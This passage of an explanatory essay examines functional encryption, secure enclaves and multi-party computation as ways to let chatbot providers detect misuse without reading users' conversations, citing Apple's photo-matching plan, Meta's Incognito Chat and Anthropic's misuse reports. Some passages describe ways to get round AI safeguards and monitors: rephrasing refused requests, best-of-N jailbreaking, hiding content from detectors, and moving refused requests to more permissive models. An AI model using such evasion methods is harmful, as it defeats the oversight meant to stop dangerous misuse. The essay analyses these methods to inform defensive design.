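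Cryptographers call this the key-escrow problem. Ananth, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pre-Constrained Encryption* that functional encryption gives users no security against the authority unless the authority "forgets" the master secret key after setup, which they consider unrealistic. An authority that deleted the key could never approve another detector, and users could not check that no copy survived.

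If the provider holds the master secret key itself, the encryption still has some use. The provider could lock the key in a device that two executives must open together, and give its safety team only functional keys. A curious employee or an intruder who obtained the log and those keys would see only scores, not text. But the company's management could issue a new key at any time, and a court or government could order it to. The encryption would therefore give users no protection from the provider beyond the promises it already makes.

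### An outside authority that never handles the data

In the example that Carpov and colleagues give of a drug company analysing patients' records, a health authority holds the master secret key.

1. The company shows the authority its complete neural network.
2. The authority decides whether the network respects patients' privacy. It would reject one that simply returned its input, for instance.
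3. If the authority approves, it issues one key for that network.
4. Patients, or their doctors, encrypt the records and send them to the company, which runs the network on its own servers.

The authority never receives a record or a result, and it does no extra work when a patient is added. With fully homomorphic encryption, it would have to take part for every patient, and if it only decrypted the results, it would not know which computation produced them.

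Patients have to trust the authority to approve only acceptable functions and not to collude with the company. Collusion would be easy. In the weighted-sum scheme, a functional key is a single number, which someone at the authority could read out over the telephone. The company could then apply the key to its own copy of the data without anyone outside noticing.

A drug study needs one key from the authority, while a chatbot provider that retrains 20 detectors every week would request more than 1,000 a year. The authority would have to compare each request with all the keys it had already issued, because the provider can combine the results from different keys. With that workload, the authority might soon approve most requests without much thought, especially if the provider paid it.

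It could not easily undo a mistake either. Revoking a key means updating the ciphertexts so that the key no longer works on them. *Functional Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* explains that nobody can guarantee all the old ciphertexts are gone, and the revoked key still works on any that remain. The paper proposes a remedy that uses quantum computing, since a key made of ordinary data can always be copied.

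### Several authorities, or none

In their 2001 paper on identity-based encryption, Boneh and Franklin suggested dividing the master secret key among several authorities. With weighted sums, the division takes only addition. The secrets (4, 6, 5) are the sum of (1, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 2), so each of two authorities could hold one list. For the detector with weights (2, −1, 4), the first authority computes 2·1 − 1·2 + 4·3 = 12 and the second computes 2·3 − 1·4 + 4·2 = 10. The provider adds the two numbers and gets 22, the same functional key as before. Neither authority can issue a key alone or needs to see the other's secrets.

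Ananth and colleagues stress that using several authorities gives no privacy once all of them are corrupt. They also mention that people who want keys may find it inconvenient to prove their credentials several times, but this hardly matters here because only the provider requests keys. A harder problem would be finding two or three organisations that are competent to judge a misuse detector and do not all answer to the same government.

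In 2018, Chotard, Dufour-Sans and colleagues proposed a scheme for computing weighted sums over many people's data without an authority to issue keys. Each person who supplies data also supplies part of every functional key, so anyone can refuse a function. This suits a few hospitals that want to pool statistics, but in a chatbot service, fraudsters would refuse any function meant to detect them.

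In 2007, Goyal proposed a different remedy, which lets users catch an authority that hands out keys it shouldn't. But it doesn't stop the authority from secretly decrypting messages itself.

More recent schemes replace the authority with a key curator, who has no secrets. In *Registered (Inner-Product) Functional Encryption* (2023), whoever wants to decrypt generates a key pair and registers the public half with the curator. The curator combines all the registered keys into one master public key, which everyone uses to encrypt. *Traitor Tracing Without Trusted Authority from Registered Functional Encryption* adds such schemes for linear and quadratic functions and makes the combining step public. A provider could therefore register its detectors, and anyone could repeat the curator's calculation to confirm that the master public key admits only those detectors.

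Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When KGC Meets Curator*, call this a zero-trust model, in contrast to the full trust that ordinary functional encryption requires. For misuse monitoring, that name slightly overstates the case, because somebody still has to inspect the registered detectors and object to bad ones, and outsiders can do so only if the provider publishes them. A detector registered today doesn't work on last year's conversations, because users' devices encrypted those under an earlier master public key. This protects users from later changes of policy, but it also prevents the provider from searching old logs for a newly discovered attack.

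### Limits that bind the authority too

Ananth and colleagues propose restricting the master secret key when it is made. In pre-constrained encryption, setup takes a rule specifying the allowed functions and produces a master key that can compute only those. Even someone who holds this key can't distinguish two messages that give the same results under every allowed function. For simple rules, such as a list of names or keywords to match exactly, the construction needs only the learning-with-errors assumption. For arbitrary rules, they proved that a construction would imply indistinguishability obfuscation, so it is no more practical than obfuscation.

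*Don’t Trust Setup! New Directions in Pre-Constrained Cryptography* (Agrawal, Kumari and Nishimaki, 2024) avoids obfuscation by fixing the whole list of functions at setup. One of its constructions reverses the usual roles in homomorphic encryption.

1. The authority encrypts a description of each detector under its own homomorphic key, and publishes these ciphertexts as the public key.
2. The user's device runs the encrypted detector on the readable conversation. It gets an encrypted verdict, which it cannot open, and sends only that.
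3. The authority decrypts the verdict.

The construction uses a form of homomorphic encryption in which the encrypted verdict reveals nothing about the conversation except the verdict. This holds even if the authority generated its keys dishonestly and has unlimited computing power. A provider could therefore be its own key authority, and users could not read the detectors that ran on their devices.

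However, the device has to do a homomorphic computation for every detector, which is infeasible for a language model on a phone. The public key also grows with the number of detectors, and Agrawal and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if the authority may be dishonest. If each function ignores its input and returns a different random string, the public key must be at least as long as all those strings together, because the definition of security requires the key to determine all the functions. As with registered schemes, a new detector needs a new public key and does not work on older conversations.

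The public key hides the detectors from users, so a dishonest authority could include one that they would never accept. A device could limit each detector's output to one bit, but that bit might reveal whether the user belongs to a trade union. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately leave this gap open, treating the approval of functions as a separate problem.

### Proving that a verdict is genuine

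A provider that bans someone and says a detector flagged the account could be lying, or could have run a different detector from the approved one. *Publicly Auditable Functional Encryption*, by Koutsos and Papadopoulos, describes a scheme that lets an auditor check such a claim without holding the functional key or reading the conversation.

For each functional key, the key authority also publishes a functional public key, which is a commitment that fixes the functional key without revealing it. The auditor asks the provider for the detector's result on a particular ciphertext. The provider returns the result with a proof that it comes from that ciphertext and the committed key. Koutsos and Papadopoulos give four versions, depending on who might be dishonest.

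| Who may cheat | What the auditor can rely on | Copies of the encryption scheme needed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The result is correct for the conversation the user encrypted | 1 |
| Provider and user | The result is correct for some valid message | 1 |
| Provider and key authority | The result is correct for the conversation the user encrypted | 4 |
| All three | The result is correct for some valid message | 4 |

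The fourth version has only selective security. In the second and fourth, a user can encrypt nonsense and get a verdict on it without any auditor being able to tell. All four versions work for any function that the underlying scheme supports. For weighted sums, Koutsos and Papadopoulos also describe a lightweight scheme that is secure against a dishonest provider, but not against a dishonest authority or user.

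Such a proof might be valuable to a banned user who appealed, or to a regulator who doubted a provider's statistics. But it doesn't show that the detector works well or respects privacy. It also doesn't show that the provider has no other keys, because a provider that had obtained a key to read conversations wouldn't tell the auditor about it.

### Judging a detector that has to stay secret

Carpov and colleagues write that deciding whether a network is acceptable is "easier said than done". Even their measurements give only a lower bound on what a classifier leaks.

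A detector with three labelled features is easy to inspect. If the weights are 2 for avoiding antivirus software, −1 for a university course and 4 for a named company, an official can argue about whether they are reasonable. A detector for embeddings is a list of 384 numbers with no labels, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it detects malware or union organising.

The authority would have to test the detector, for example by running it on a large set of sample conversations and examining what it flags. This would reveal a detector that flagged half of all conversations about trade unions, but probably not one that also reacted to the name of a small newspaper, unless the sample included that name. Checking whether the provider has enough keys to solve for the whole embedding is easier, because it takes only routine algebra.

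If the provider published the detector, thousands of outsiders could help test it, but the people it is meant to catch could also learn how to evade it. With the weights above, the conversation from the earlier sections scored 13. If the threshold were 10, a fraudster who knew the weights could lower the score to 9 by mentioning a university course four more times. Email companies have the same problem. Ananth and colleagues object to a scheme in which each user would issue a spam-filter key to Gmail, because Gmail would have to show its private algorithm to every user.

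Function-hiding schemes conceal the function from the person who holds the functional key. They work only if that person can't encrypt messages of their own choice. Otherwise, they could encrypt the list (1, 0, 0), apply the key and read off the first weight. In misuse monitoring, the key holder is the provider that wrote the detector, so these schemes would hide it from someone who already knows it. Ordinary functional encryption already hides the detector from users if the provider and the authority keep it secret, because users' devices need only the public parameters.

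When the detector is secret, users can't know what it looks for or notice when it changes. Someone wrongly flagged can't argue that the detector is faulty, and outside researchers can't test whether it flags speakers of one dialect or members of one religion more often than others. Users have to rely on the few people at the key authority who have seen the detector to find such problems.

### Apple's plan to match photographs

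The best precedent for a dispute over such a system comes from Apple, which announced in August 2021 that it would compare photographs uploaded to iCloud with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple planned to use a cryptographic protocol for matching two secret lists rather than functional encryption, but the purpose was similar. The company would learn one permitted result about private data, and a secret list would determine that result. Apple (2021) describes the steps in a security review.

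1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each photograph, a fingerprint that stays the same if someone resizes or crops the picture.
2. It compares the fingerprint with an encrypted list stored on the phone, without learning whether there is a match. It uploads the result in an encrypted "safety voucher", which also contains a low-resolution copy of the photograph.
3. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only if the account exceeds a threshold, initially 30 matches. Below the threshold they can't even count the matches, because the phone mixes in dummy vouchers.
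4. The servers check the opened copies against a second, independent hash. Apple's reviewers then look at them, and if they confirm abuse, they disable the account and report it to a child safety organisation.

Apple chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. In a test on 100 million harmless photographs, the fingerprints produced 3 false matches. Apple assumed a far worse rate of one in a million, and libraries larger than any that existed. If false matches are independent, then even at that rate a library would need between five and six million photographs for the chance of 30 false matches to reach one in a trillion. An attacker could still make harmless pictures with matching fingerprints and send them to a victim, and the second hash was meant to catch these. The blog Educated Guesswork noted that this hash was less vulnerable to attack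 because it ran on servers, not phones.

A similar threshold would work less well for a misuse detector, because its errors aren't independent. A thriller writer who sets off the detector once will probably set it off in 30 conversations about the same book, while someone planning a poisoning may ask only once.

Most of the criticism concerned the list, since the phone would have searched for whatever was on it. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* warned of a framework for mass surveillance around the world and reported that more than 90 civil society organisations had urged Apple to drop the plan. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, 2026) sorts the main objections into three groups. A government could press Apple to search for other material, such as politically disruptive images. An insider or a hacker could secretly add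 pictures to the list. People who shared abuse images could alter them to avoid a match.

Apple replied that it would include a fingerprint only if at least two child safety organisations in countries with different governments had supplied it. It would publish a digest of the encrypted list so that users could check that their phones had the same one, and it would let auditors confirm how the list was made. Apple also said that if a government did insert a picture, Apple's reviewers would see that it did not show abuse. It promised to refuse all requests to add other material. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple introduced the rule requiring sources in different countries, and published the threshold, only after the first objections.

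These were serious safeguards, and a misuse monitor would benefit from equivalents. The rule about two countries would have stopped one government from acting alone, though not two that cooperated. It also required suitable partners, and Parsons discusses how hard it might be to find reputable ones in *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The promise to refuse was a weaker safeguard. Canetti and colleagues observe that Apple had already made other concessions to governments and never specified the audits in detail.

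They also found a new leak, five years after the announcement. To save space, Apple encrypts some files under a key derived from the file itself, so two users who store the same photograph produce the same ciphertext. Once Apple had identified a forbidden photograph in one account, it could have looked for the same ciphertext in others, including accounts with far fewer than 30 matches. The proofs for the matching protocol did not cover this leak, because it came from the separate storage system. A chatbot provider also runs many systems alongside its detector, and these could cause similar leaks.

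Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a campaign group, much as its critics had argued, that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

### Letting the public check a secret list

Researchers have since tried to replace some of Apple's promises with proofs. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols. The first proves that outside groups have approved the secret list. The second proves that the list does not contain a particular lawful picture, so a newspaper could confirm that nobody was searching for its photograph of a protest. The third eventually tells users about false matches in their accounts. Scheffler and colleagues say that the protocols are practical but that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the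 list or the software.

Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, describe a system that reveals who first sent a message if the message is on a list of illegal content and a recipient reports it. One or more outside organisations certify the entries allowed on the list, and every user's software can verify that the public key contains only certified entries, without learning what they are. If several organisations take part, an attacker would have to corrupt all of them and the service's operator while the operator was generating the key. Signing or checking a message takes tens of milliseconds, and a signature adds about 3.5 kilobytes.

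Bartusek and colleagues also found a gap in Apple's security proof. Apple's protocol limited how many fingerprints the list could contain, but the proof did not rule out a dishonest server hiding many more in it than an honest one would use. They show how to close the gap with little overhead.

This works well for lists, where each entry is one picture that a certifier can look at. A misuse detector has no entries, and it must classify an unlimited number of texts that nobody has written yet. A provider could prove that an outside body had approved a certain set of weights, but that body would still have to judge the weights. *Policy Compliant Secure Messaging* (Alwen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) moves from lists to general content policies, which may be any yes-or-no function of a message. Its protocol keeps compliant messages private and reports the others before delivery, whether or not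 the policy is a good one.

### Whether governments should supervise the monitoring

A government could require misuse monitoring, choose the permitted functions, or act as the key authority. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) argues for carefully limited legal requirements in the United States, mainly because AI could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Companies already monitor their users under rules they write themselves, and a nervous company may hand over more data than it has to. A clear law could prevent disasters and protect privacy better than this arrangement does.

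De Mello Barreto considers two models. The first is the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find but not to search for it. Its disadvantage is that a company may prefer not to look. The second is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records. But conversations with a chatbot are more intimate than bank records, and the courts have given some digital records stronger protection since a 2018 decision on mobile phone locations.

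An AI monitoring law might therefore need stricter safeguards. De Mello Barreto suggests that software should scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, that companies should not pass on unflagged conversations in bulk, and that they should delete data after a fixed time. Under this proposal, police could not use the data for lesser offences, an independent board would watch for any expansion of the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access. Functional keys could mathematically enforce the limits on scanning and bulk sharing, but the other safeguards would still depend on the law.

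The legal argument is also a reason not to make the government the key authority, at least in the United States. Courts have accepted the reporting law because private companies choose whether to search, and the constitutional limits on searches apply only to the government. If a federal agency approved each detector and issued its key, a defendant could plausibly argue that the agency had carried out the search.

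In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Green (2025) fears that no technical safeguard will hold. Green had watched Britain and the European Union debate laws on scanning private messages. The European proposal covered both known and new abuse images, and at times conversations in which adults groom children. The British one extended to hate speech, terrorism and fraud, and one amendment would have added pictures of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats. Detecting most of these requires AI that understands private messages. Once companies have built such a system, Green argues, governments will want to ask it other questions, such as whether a user is cheating on their taxes. They may call this privacy-preserving because the police read no messages and hear only about people who are probably guilty.

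That almost exactly describes what a functional key offers, so the objection applies fully. De Mello Barreto relies on statutes and oversight boards to keep the list of questions short, while Green doubts that politicians will leave it short once a longer one is technically easy. Apple's experience supports Green in part, since the demands to widen the British and European proposals came before anyone had built the systems. However, providers can already read ordinary chatbot logs, and a government can already ask them about anything in those logs. Requiring a new key from an independent authority for each new question would make it harder to widen the search than it is now.

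In ordinary functional encryption, new keys also work on old conversations, so a government that took control of the key-issuing authority could run new checks on everything users had written for years. If the provider fixed the permitted functions before users encrypted anything, as in Agrawal and colleagues' scheme, a new law could affect only later conversations.

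## What is encrypted when the model must read the prompt

The model in an ordinary chatbot has to compute on the words of the prompt, so the provider's servers hold the prompt in readable form while the model works on it, and they hold the readable reply before sending it. This differs from the setup described so far, in which the provider holds only encrypted conversations. A functional key that reveals only a flag therefore protects users from the provider only if the provider discards those readable copies or never has them.

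### Encrypting the log after the model has answered

The easiest arrangement leaves the model unchanged. The provider answers the prompt as usual, encrypts the conversation under the key authority's public parameters, stores the ciphertext and deletes the original. Users need no new software. Because an honest provider encrypts the text itself, it can be sure that the log matches what the model received.

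This protects old conversations from intruders and curious employees, and it limits what a legal demand for old records can obtain. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, reports that the court in the copyright lawsuit between the *New York Times* and OpenAI compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million chats. If OpenAI had kept only encrypted chats, it could have handed over only ciphertexts and verdicts, unless the court got a new key from the authority.

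Encryption can greatly reduce what an intruder could copy, even though every prompt is readable for a while. If the provider kept the readable text for one minute instead of 30 days (43,200 minutes), an intruder who copied everything readable at one moment would get about 1/43,000 as much.

But an intruder who stays in the live servers can copy each prompt as it arrives, and so can an employee with access to the model's input. A court could order the provider to save a suspect's future conversations before encrypting them. Users also have to trust that the provider deleted the originals, because a ciphertext is no evidence that other copies don't exist, and copies easily end up in backups and error logs by accident. A provider may also exclude its monitoring records from the encryption. Google Cloud lets business customers manage their own encryption keys, but if its classifiers flag a prompt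 as suspicious, it may store the prompt for up to 90 days in a log that those keys do not cover.

Deleting the originals is also a problem because users expect to reopen old conversations, and the model needs the earlier text to continue them. The functional keys can't recover that text, so the history would have to stay on the user's device or in a second store encrypted under a key that only the user holds.

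### Running the model inside a secure enclave

Private inference means running the model on a prompt that the provider's staff and ordinary systems cannot read. Current services do this with secure enclaves. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 and is working with Google Cloud to expand it to Google's cloud. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which at first summarised WhatsApp messages and suggested wording. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

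On 13 May 2026, Meta extended its system to whole conversations with its chatbot, in a mode called Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, regard this as the first real deployment of a chatbot mode in which the provider restricts its own access by design rather than by promise. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how a request travels.

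1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, runs. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but not the content. Meta sees an encrypted request without the address, at least until the system has chosen a machine to handle it.
3. The enclave sends a signed report of the software it is running. The phone checks the report against a public log signed by Cloudflare, and sends nothing if the check fails.
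4. The phone encrypts the prompt with a temporary key that only the phone and the enclave hold. The enclave decrypts it, the model writes a reply, and the enclave encrypts the reply and keeps no record of either.

The prompt is therefore readable in Meta's data centre only inside the enclave. Christakis and Swire call this the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service whose servers must do the computing. It isn't identical, because users have to trust the chips, the software and the relay.

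Outside audits give some idea of how much trust this requires. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in how the enclave detected the hardware around it. Someone who controlled the host computer could have used a fake device with access to the enclave's memory to extract messages, while the signed report still looked valid. Meta fixed this and seven other high-severity problems before launch. Physical attacks are harder to fix. According to *Private AI clouds*, researchers in 2025 broke the enclaves of AMD, Intel and Nvidia with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacks required physical access to the machine, which a provider has in its own data centre.

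Some text also leaves the enclave on purpose. If a response requires current information, the model writes a search query of up to 100 characters. The enclave sends this query unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, and users can turn searching off. But a query about a rare disease in a small town could reveal a good deal about the prompt.

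Enclaves cover only part of what these companies do with AI. Meta's personal assistant, Muse, gives each user a virtual machine. Company policy forbids Meta to look inside it, though SiliconANGLE reports that Meta technically could. Meta plans a version in which users hold the keys. In September, *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported that this version was not yet available and that Meta trains its models on Muse conversations by default.

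### What the operators can learn about misuse

In their ordinary services, OpenAI and Google can send a flagged conversation to a reviewer. The enclave systems of Apple, Google and Meta are meant to prevent this by keeping every employee from opening the text.

Christakis and Swire summarise the result for Meta as "cannot read, cannot moderate". Automated moderation continues inside the enclave, and a person sees a message only if the user reports it. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports that the system's guardrails will refuse harmful or illegal requests. The white paper promises "abuse detection", but there the phrase refers to detecting tampering with the servers. It also allows for models that classify their inputs, but Meta has designed the system so that it can't see their results. The system even hides the size of the traffic to and from a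 classifier, because the size could reveal the verdict. Functional encryption would instead let Meta see the verdict and nothing else.

A user whose request is refused can rephrase it and try again. Meta could notice a hundred such attempts from one account in its ordinary service, but in Incognito Chat it can't connect them, and it has no log to search afterwards because the conversations disappear. The remaining control is that each anonymous credential works only a finite number of times, which limits the volume of requests.

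Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a still stricter rule, under which staff cannot open users' data even in an emergency. The system discards the data when the session ends. A separate server checks the device and exchanges its credentials for an anonymous token, which Google also uses to limit the number of requests. Google sees only anonymous statistics about how people use a feature, so it could perhaps learn that requests about malware had doubled, but not who had sent them. The document covers insiders, hackers and software errors at length, but not people who misuse the model.

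According to Christakis and Swire, Apple's system, like Meta's, runs the model inside an enclave and gives the operator no access to readable text. Apple therefore can't review a suspicious request by reading it either.

The anonymity in these systems would be a problem for functional encryption too. Meta and Google separate the user's identity from the request, so a verdict that left the enclave would not be linked to an account. The provider might learn that somebody had asked for ransomware, and when, but could not ban that person. The encrypted logs in the earlier sections have account details next to each ciphertext, so a provider would have to give up some of this anonymity to use them.

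*Private AI clouds* quotes OpenAI's long-term plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device, so that even OpenAI can't read them. As a compromise, automated systems would still look for safety problems, and only the most serious, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". The essay argues that this exception is unlikely to stay narrow, because a provider that can see messages meeting certain criteria can later change the criteria. It proposes that the enclave itself publish verifiable figures on how often the exception is used.

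People disagree about whether losing human review is acceptable. The blog post *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* welcomes the new mode and asks every provider to offer one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, also thinks questions to an AI should stay private, but in BBC comments quoted by eWeek he sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for the replies. Christakis and Swire argue that the right amount of encryption depends on which app the chatbot is in. WhatsApp's users already expected that Meta could not read their messages, while ChatGPT's users were never promised this. The distinction seems reasonable for deciding what users are owed, but a question about explosives is equally dangerous in either app.

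### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Cryptography can also keep the prompt from the provider without an enclave. With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider would run the model on an encrypted prompt and return a reply that only the user's device could decrypt, so a physical attack on the provider's hardware would reveal neither the prompt nor the reply. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Homomorphic encryption handles additions and multiplications well, but language models also need exponentials and comparisons, which designers must approximate or compute another way.

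Secure multi-party computation usually splits the work between two separately managed servers. The device divides every number into two shares that look random. Suppose the number is 13 and the arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 113 counts as 13. The device can send 40 to one server and 73 to the other. To multiply by a weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share. The first gets 120, which wraps to 20, and the second gets 219, which wraps to 19. The new shares add up to 39, which is 3 × 13, and the shares held by either server alone reveal nothing about the 13.

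Comparisons are harder, because neither share alone shows whether the hidden number is above a threshold. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses function secret sharing. The servers add a secret random number *r* to the hidden number *x* and reveal only *x* + *r*, which looks random. Each server then applies a key, prepared in advance, that gives it a share of the answer. The keys can safely be used only once, because if the servers used the same *r* for two numbers, subtracting the revealed values would give the exact difference between them.

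Earlier systems needed a separate protocol for each kind of non-linear step. *FuseFSS* translates them all into one batch of comparisons and one table lookup, which makes it 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as Sigma, the previous best system of this type. Ma and colleagues also tried to run two systems of other types, BOLT and BumbleBee.

| System | Model | Length of text | Time | Data exchanged | One-time keys |
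|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS | BERT-base | 128 tokens | 1.1 seconds | 0.9 GB | 13.7 GB |
| FuseFSS | GPT-2 | 128 tokens | 1.1 seconds | 0.8 GB | 11.9 GB |
| FuseFSS | GPT-2 | 512 tokens | 3.9 seconds | 4.5 GB | Not given |
| FuseFSS | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds | Not given | 160 GB |
| BOLT | BERT | 128 tokens | 5 to 6 minutes | 58 GB | Not given |
| BumbleBee | GPT-2 | 128 tokens | Nearly 5 minutes | Not given | Not given |

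BOLT combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation. BOLT and BumbleBee are slower than *FuseFSS*, partly because they were timed on CPUs while *FuseFSS* ran on two GPUs. Unlike *FuseFSS*, they don't need a pair of independent servers.

BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards. Llama 3.1 is closer to a useful chatbot, but 64 tokens are only about 50 words, and the 160 gigabytes of keys work for only one run. A service handling a billion such runs a day would need 160 exabytes of new keys daily. A model also normally runs once for every token it writes. If each run took as long as this one, a 300-token reply would take about 53 minutes. Reusing computation between tokens would shorten this, but a longer prompt would lengthen it.

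The *FuseFSS* times are also for two machines side by side. For servers connected over a wide-area network, Ma and colleagues project that BERT-base would take about 10 seconds instead of 1.1. They assume that both servers follow the protocol and don't share what they see, and that a trusted party prepares the keys. An enclave avoids nearly all of this overhead, which probably explains why Apple, Google and Meta chose enclaves despite their weaker guarantees. Google says the infrastructure behind its system can serve millions of queries per second.

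If private inference becomes more efficient, it will create the same monitoring problem as the enclaves. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that it could make powerful models easier to use without revealing the inputs, and "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention". They suggest that a service could partly compensate by controlling access, limiting the number of requests, and auditing outputs where the system reveals them anyway.

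Access control lets a provider exclude known offenders, but the provider must first identify them. Request limits work against attacks that need hundreds of attempts, such as the best-of-N jailbreaking that worries Anthropic, but they do little about someone who needs one good answer. Auditing outputs suits a service that reveals its result to an organisation, such as a hospital that receives a risk score. In a private chatbot, only the user receives the reply. An auditor who could read the replies would also learn most of what the prompts were about, since a reply about divorce law usually follows a question about divorce.

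### Whether the log matches the prompt

Functional encryption could in principle fill this gap. The user's device would send the prompt to the model by private inference and send a second copy, encrypted for the misuse detector, to the log. But Boneh and colleagues' definition of functional encryption guarantees only a correct result for the encrypted message, and doesn't require that message to match the one the model received. A dishonest user could encrypt a different message for the log, and the provider would get a correct result for a message the model never received.

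A user who encrypts the prompt for the log could encrypt a different text from the one the model reads. A provider that reads prompts can prevent this by encrypting them itself. The problem remains when the provider can't see the prompt, which is also when functional encryption would be most useful. The auditable schemes of Koutsos and Papadopoulos wouldn't reveal the substitution.

A proof of consistency would show that two ciphertexts contain the same text. It is a zero-knowledge proof, which means it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Garg and colleagues' scheme for arbitrary functions already includes one, because the device encrypts each message twice. A method that goes back to work by Schnorr in 1989 shows how such a proof can work for a single number *x*.

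Suppose one ciphertext uses the public key *h*₁ and consists of *g*^*r* and *c*₁ = *h*₁^*r* · *g*^*x*. The other uses *h*₂ and consists of *g*^*s* and *c*₂ = *h*₂^*s* · *g*^*x*. If *x* is the same in both, dividing *c*₁ by *c*₂ cancels *g*^*x* and leaves *h*₁^*r* / *h*₂^*s*. The device therefore has to prove that it knows an *r* and an *s* that produce *g*^*r*, *g*^*s* and this quotient, without disclosing either exponent.

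1. The device picks random numbers *a* and *b*, and sends *g*^*a*, *g*^*b* and *h*₁^*a* / *h*₂^*b*.
2. The provider replies with a random number *e*.
3. The device sends *a* + *er* and *b* + *es*. The random *a* and *b* hide *r* and *s*.
4. The provider raises *g*, *h*₁ and *h*₂ to these powers and checks the results against what it already has. For example, *h*₁^(*a* + *er*) / *h*₂^(*b* + *es*) must equal the third value from step 1 multiplied by (*c*₁/*c*₂)^*e*.

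If the ciphertexts contain different numbers, the checks can succeed for at most one value of *e*, and the device has to commit in step 1, before it knows which value the provider will choose. With a 256-bit *e*, the chance that such ciphertexts pass the checks is negligible.

This proof takes a few milliseconds, but one for a chatbot would take much more computation. The model would receive the prompt under a different kind of encryption from the log's, and the log might contain an embedding instead of the text. In that case, the device would have to prove that it had run the embedding model correctly on that prompt, including every multiplication by tens of millions of weights. Such proofs are possible for neural networks, but producing one takes far more computation than running the network. If the detector also needs the model's reply, the device must prove that it logged the reply it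 actually received. The provider would also have to refuse any request that arrived without a valid log entry, since a proof about one entry doesn't show that the log is complete.

An enclave offers a simpler solution, because it can give the model a text and encrypt that same text for the log. Meta already does something similar for its AI glasses, which need to remember earlier conversations. According to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the enclave encrypts the stored information with a key that the user provides, and Meta keeps only the ciphertext. If the enclave instead encrypted with the public parameters of a functional encryption scheme, the user's device could not substitute another text, and users could check the enclave's software before sending anything.

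Nobody appears to have published a system in which an enclave reads the prompt and then encrypts the conversation with functional encryption. A fair objection is that the enclave could run the misuse detector itself, which would allow a far better detector than functional encryption does. The best reason to use functional encryption anyway is to protect old conversations. Without it, an enclave needs a key that decrypts last year's log to run a new detector on it, and an intruder could use that key to read everything. With functional encryption, the enclave would hold only public parameters after it finished with a conversation, so a later break-in would not expose the log.

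## What misuse detection needs from the logs

Investigators use logs to flag a single conversation that looks harmful, to link conversations that each look harmless alone, and to search stored conversations for a threat they have just learned about. OpenAI and Anthropic have published cases of all three. Functional encryption works fairly well for flagging but badly for linking. It makes later searches possible, but each new key works on everyone's old conversations.

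### Flagging one conversation

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. They planned to infect live animals repeatedly and keep the most harmful variants from each round. Such work can help vaccine research, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated further because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute.

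Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. It disguised their location, used a service with zero data retention to hide the content, and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

In all the schemes described so far, a key takes one ciphertext and returns one result. Such a single-input scheme could have raised the first alarm. A weighted sum of an embedding would probably detect a text about making viruses more transmissible, but it might well miss the name of the institute, which is one phrase in a long application. Everything the investigators learned afterwards came from accounts, network traffic and other conversations.

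Even readable text doesn't always contain enough information for a classifier to detect misuse. Anthropic describes a customer who had Claude draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded because the biological classifier was designed to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that it should offer advanced biology only to users whose legitimacy it has checked. Encrypting the logs wouldn't interfere with that check, which depends on knowing who the user is.

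### Linking conversations across time and accounts

A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. The apps assured users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic says each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the deception or the payments. Other evidence exposed the fraud, including developers' documents about a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app.

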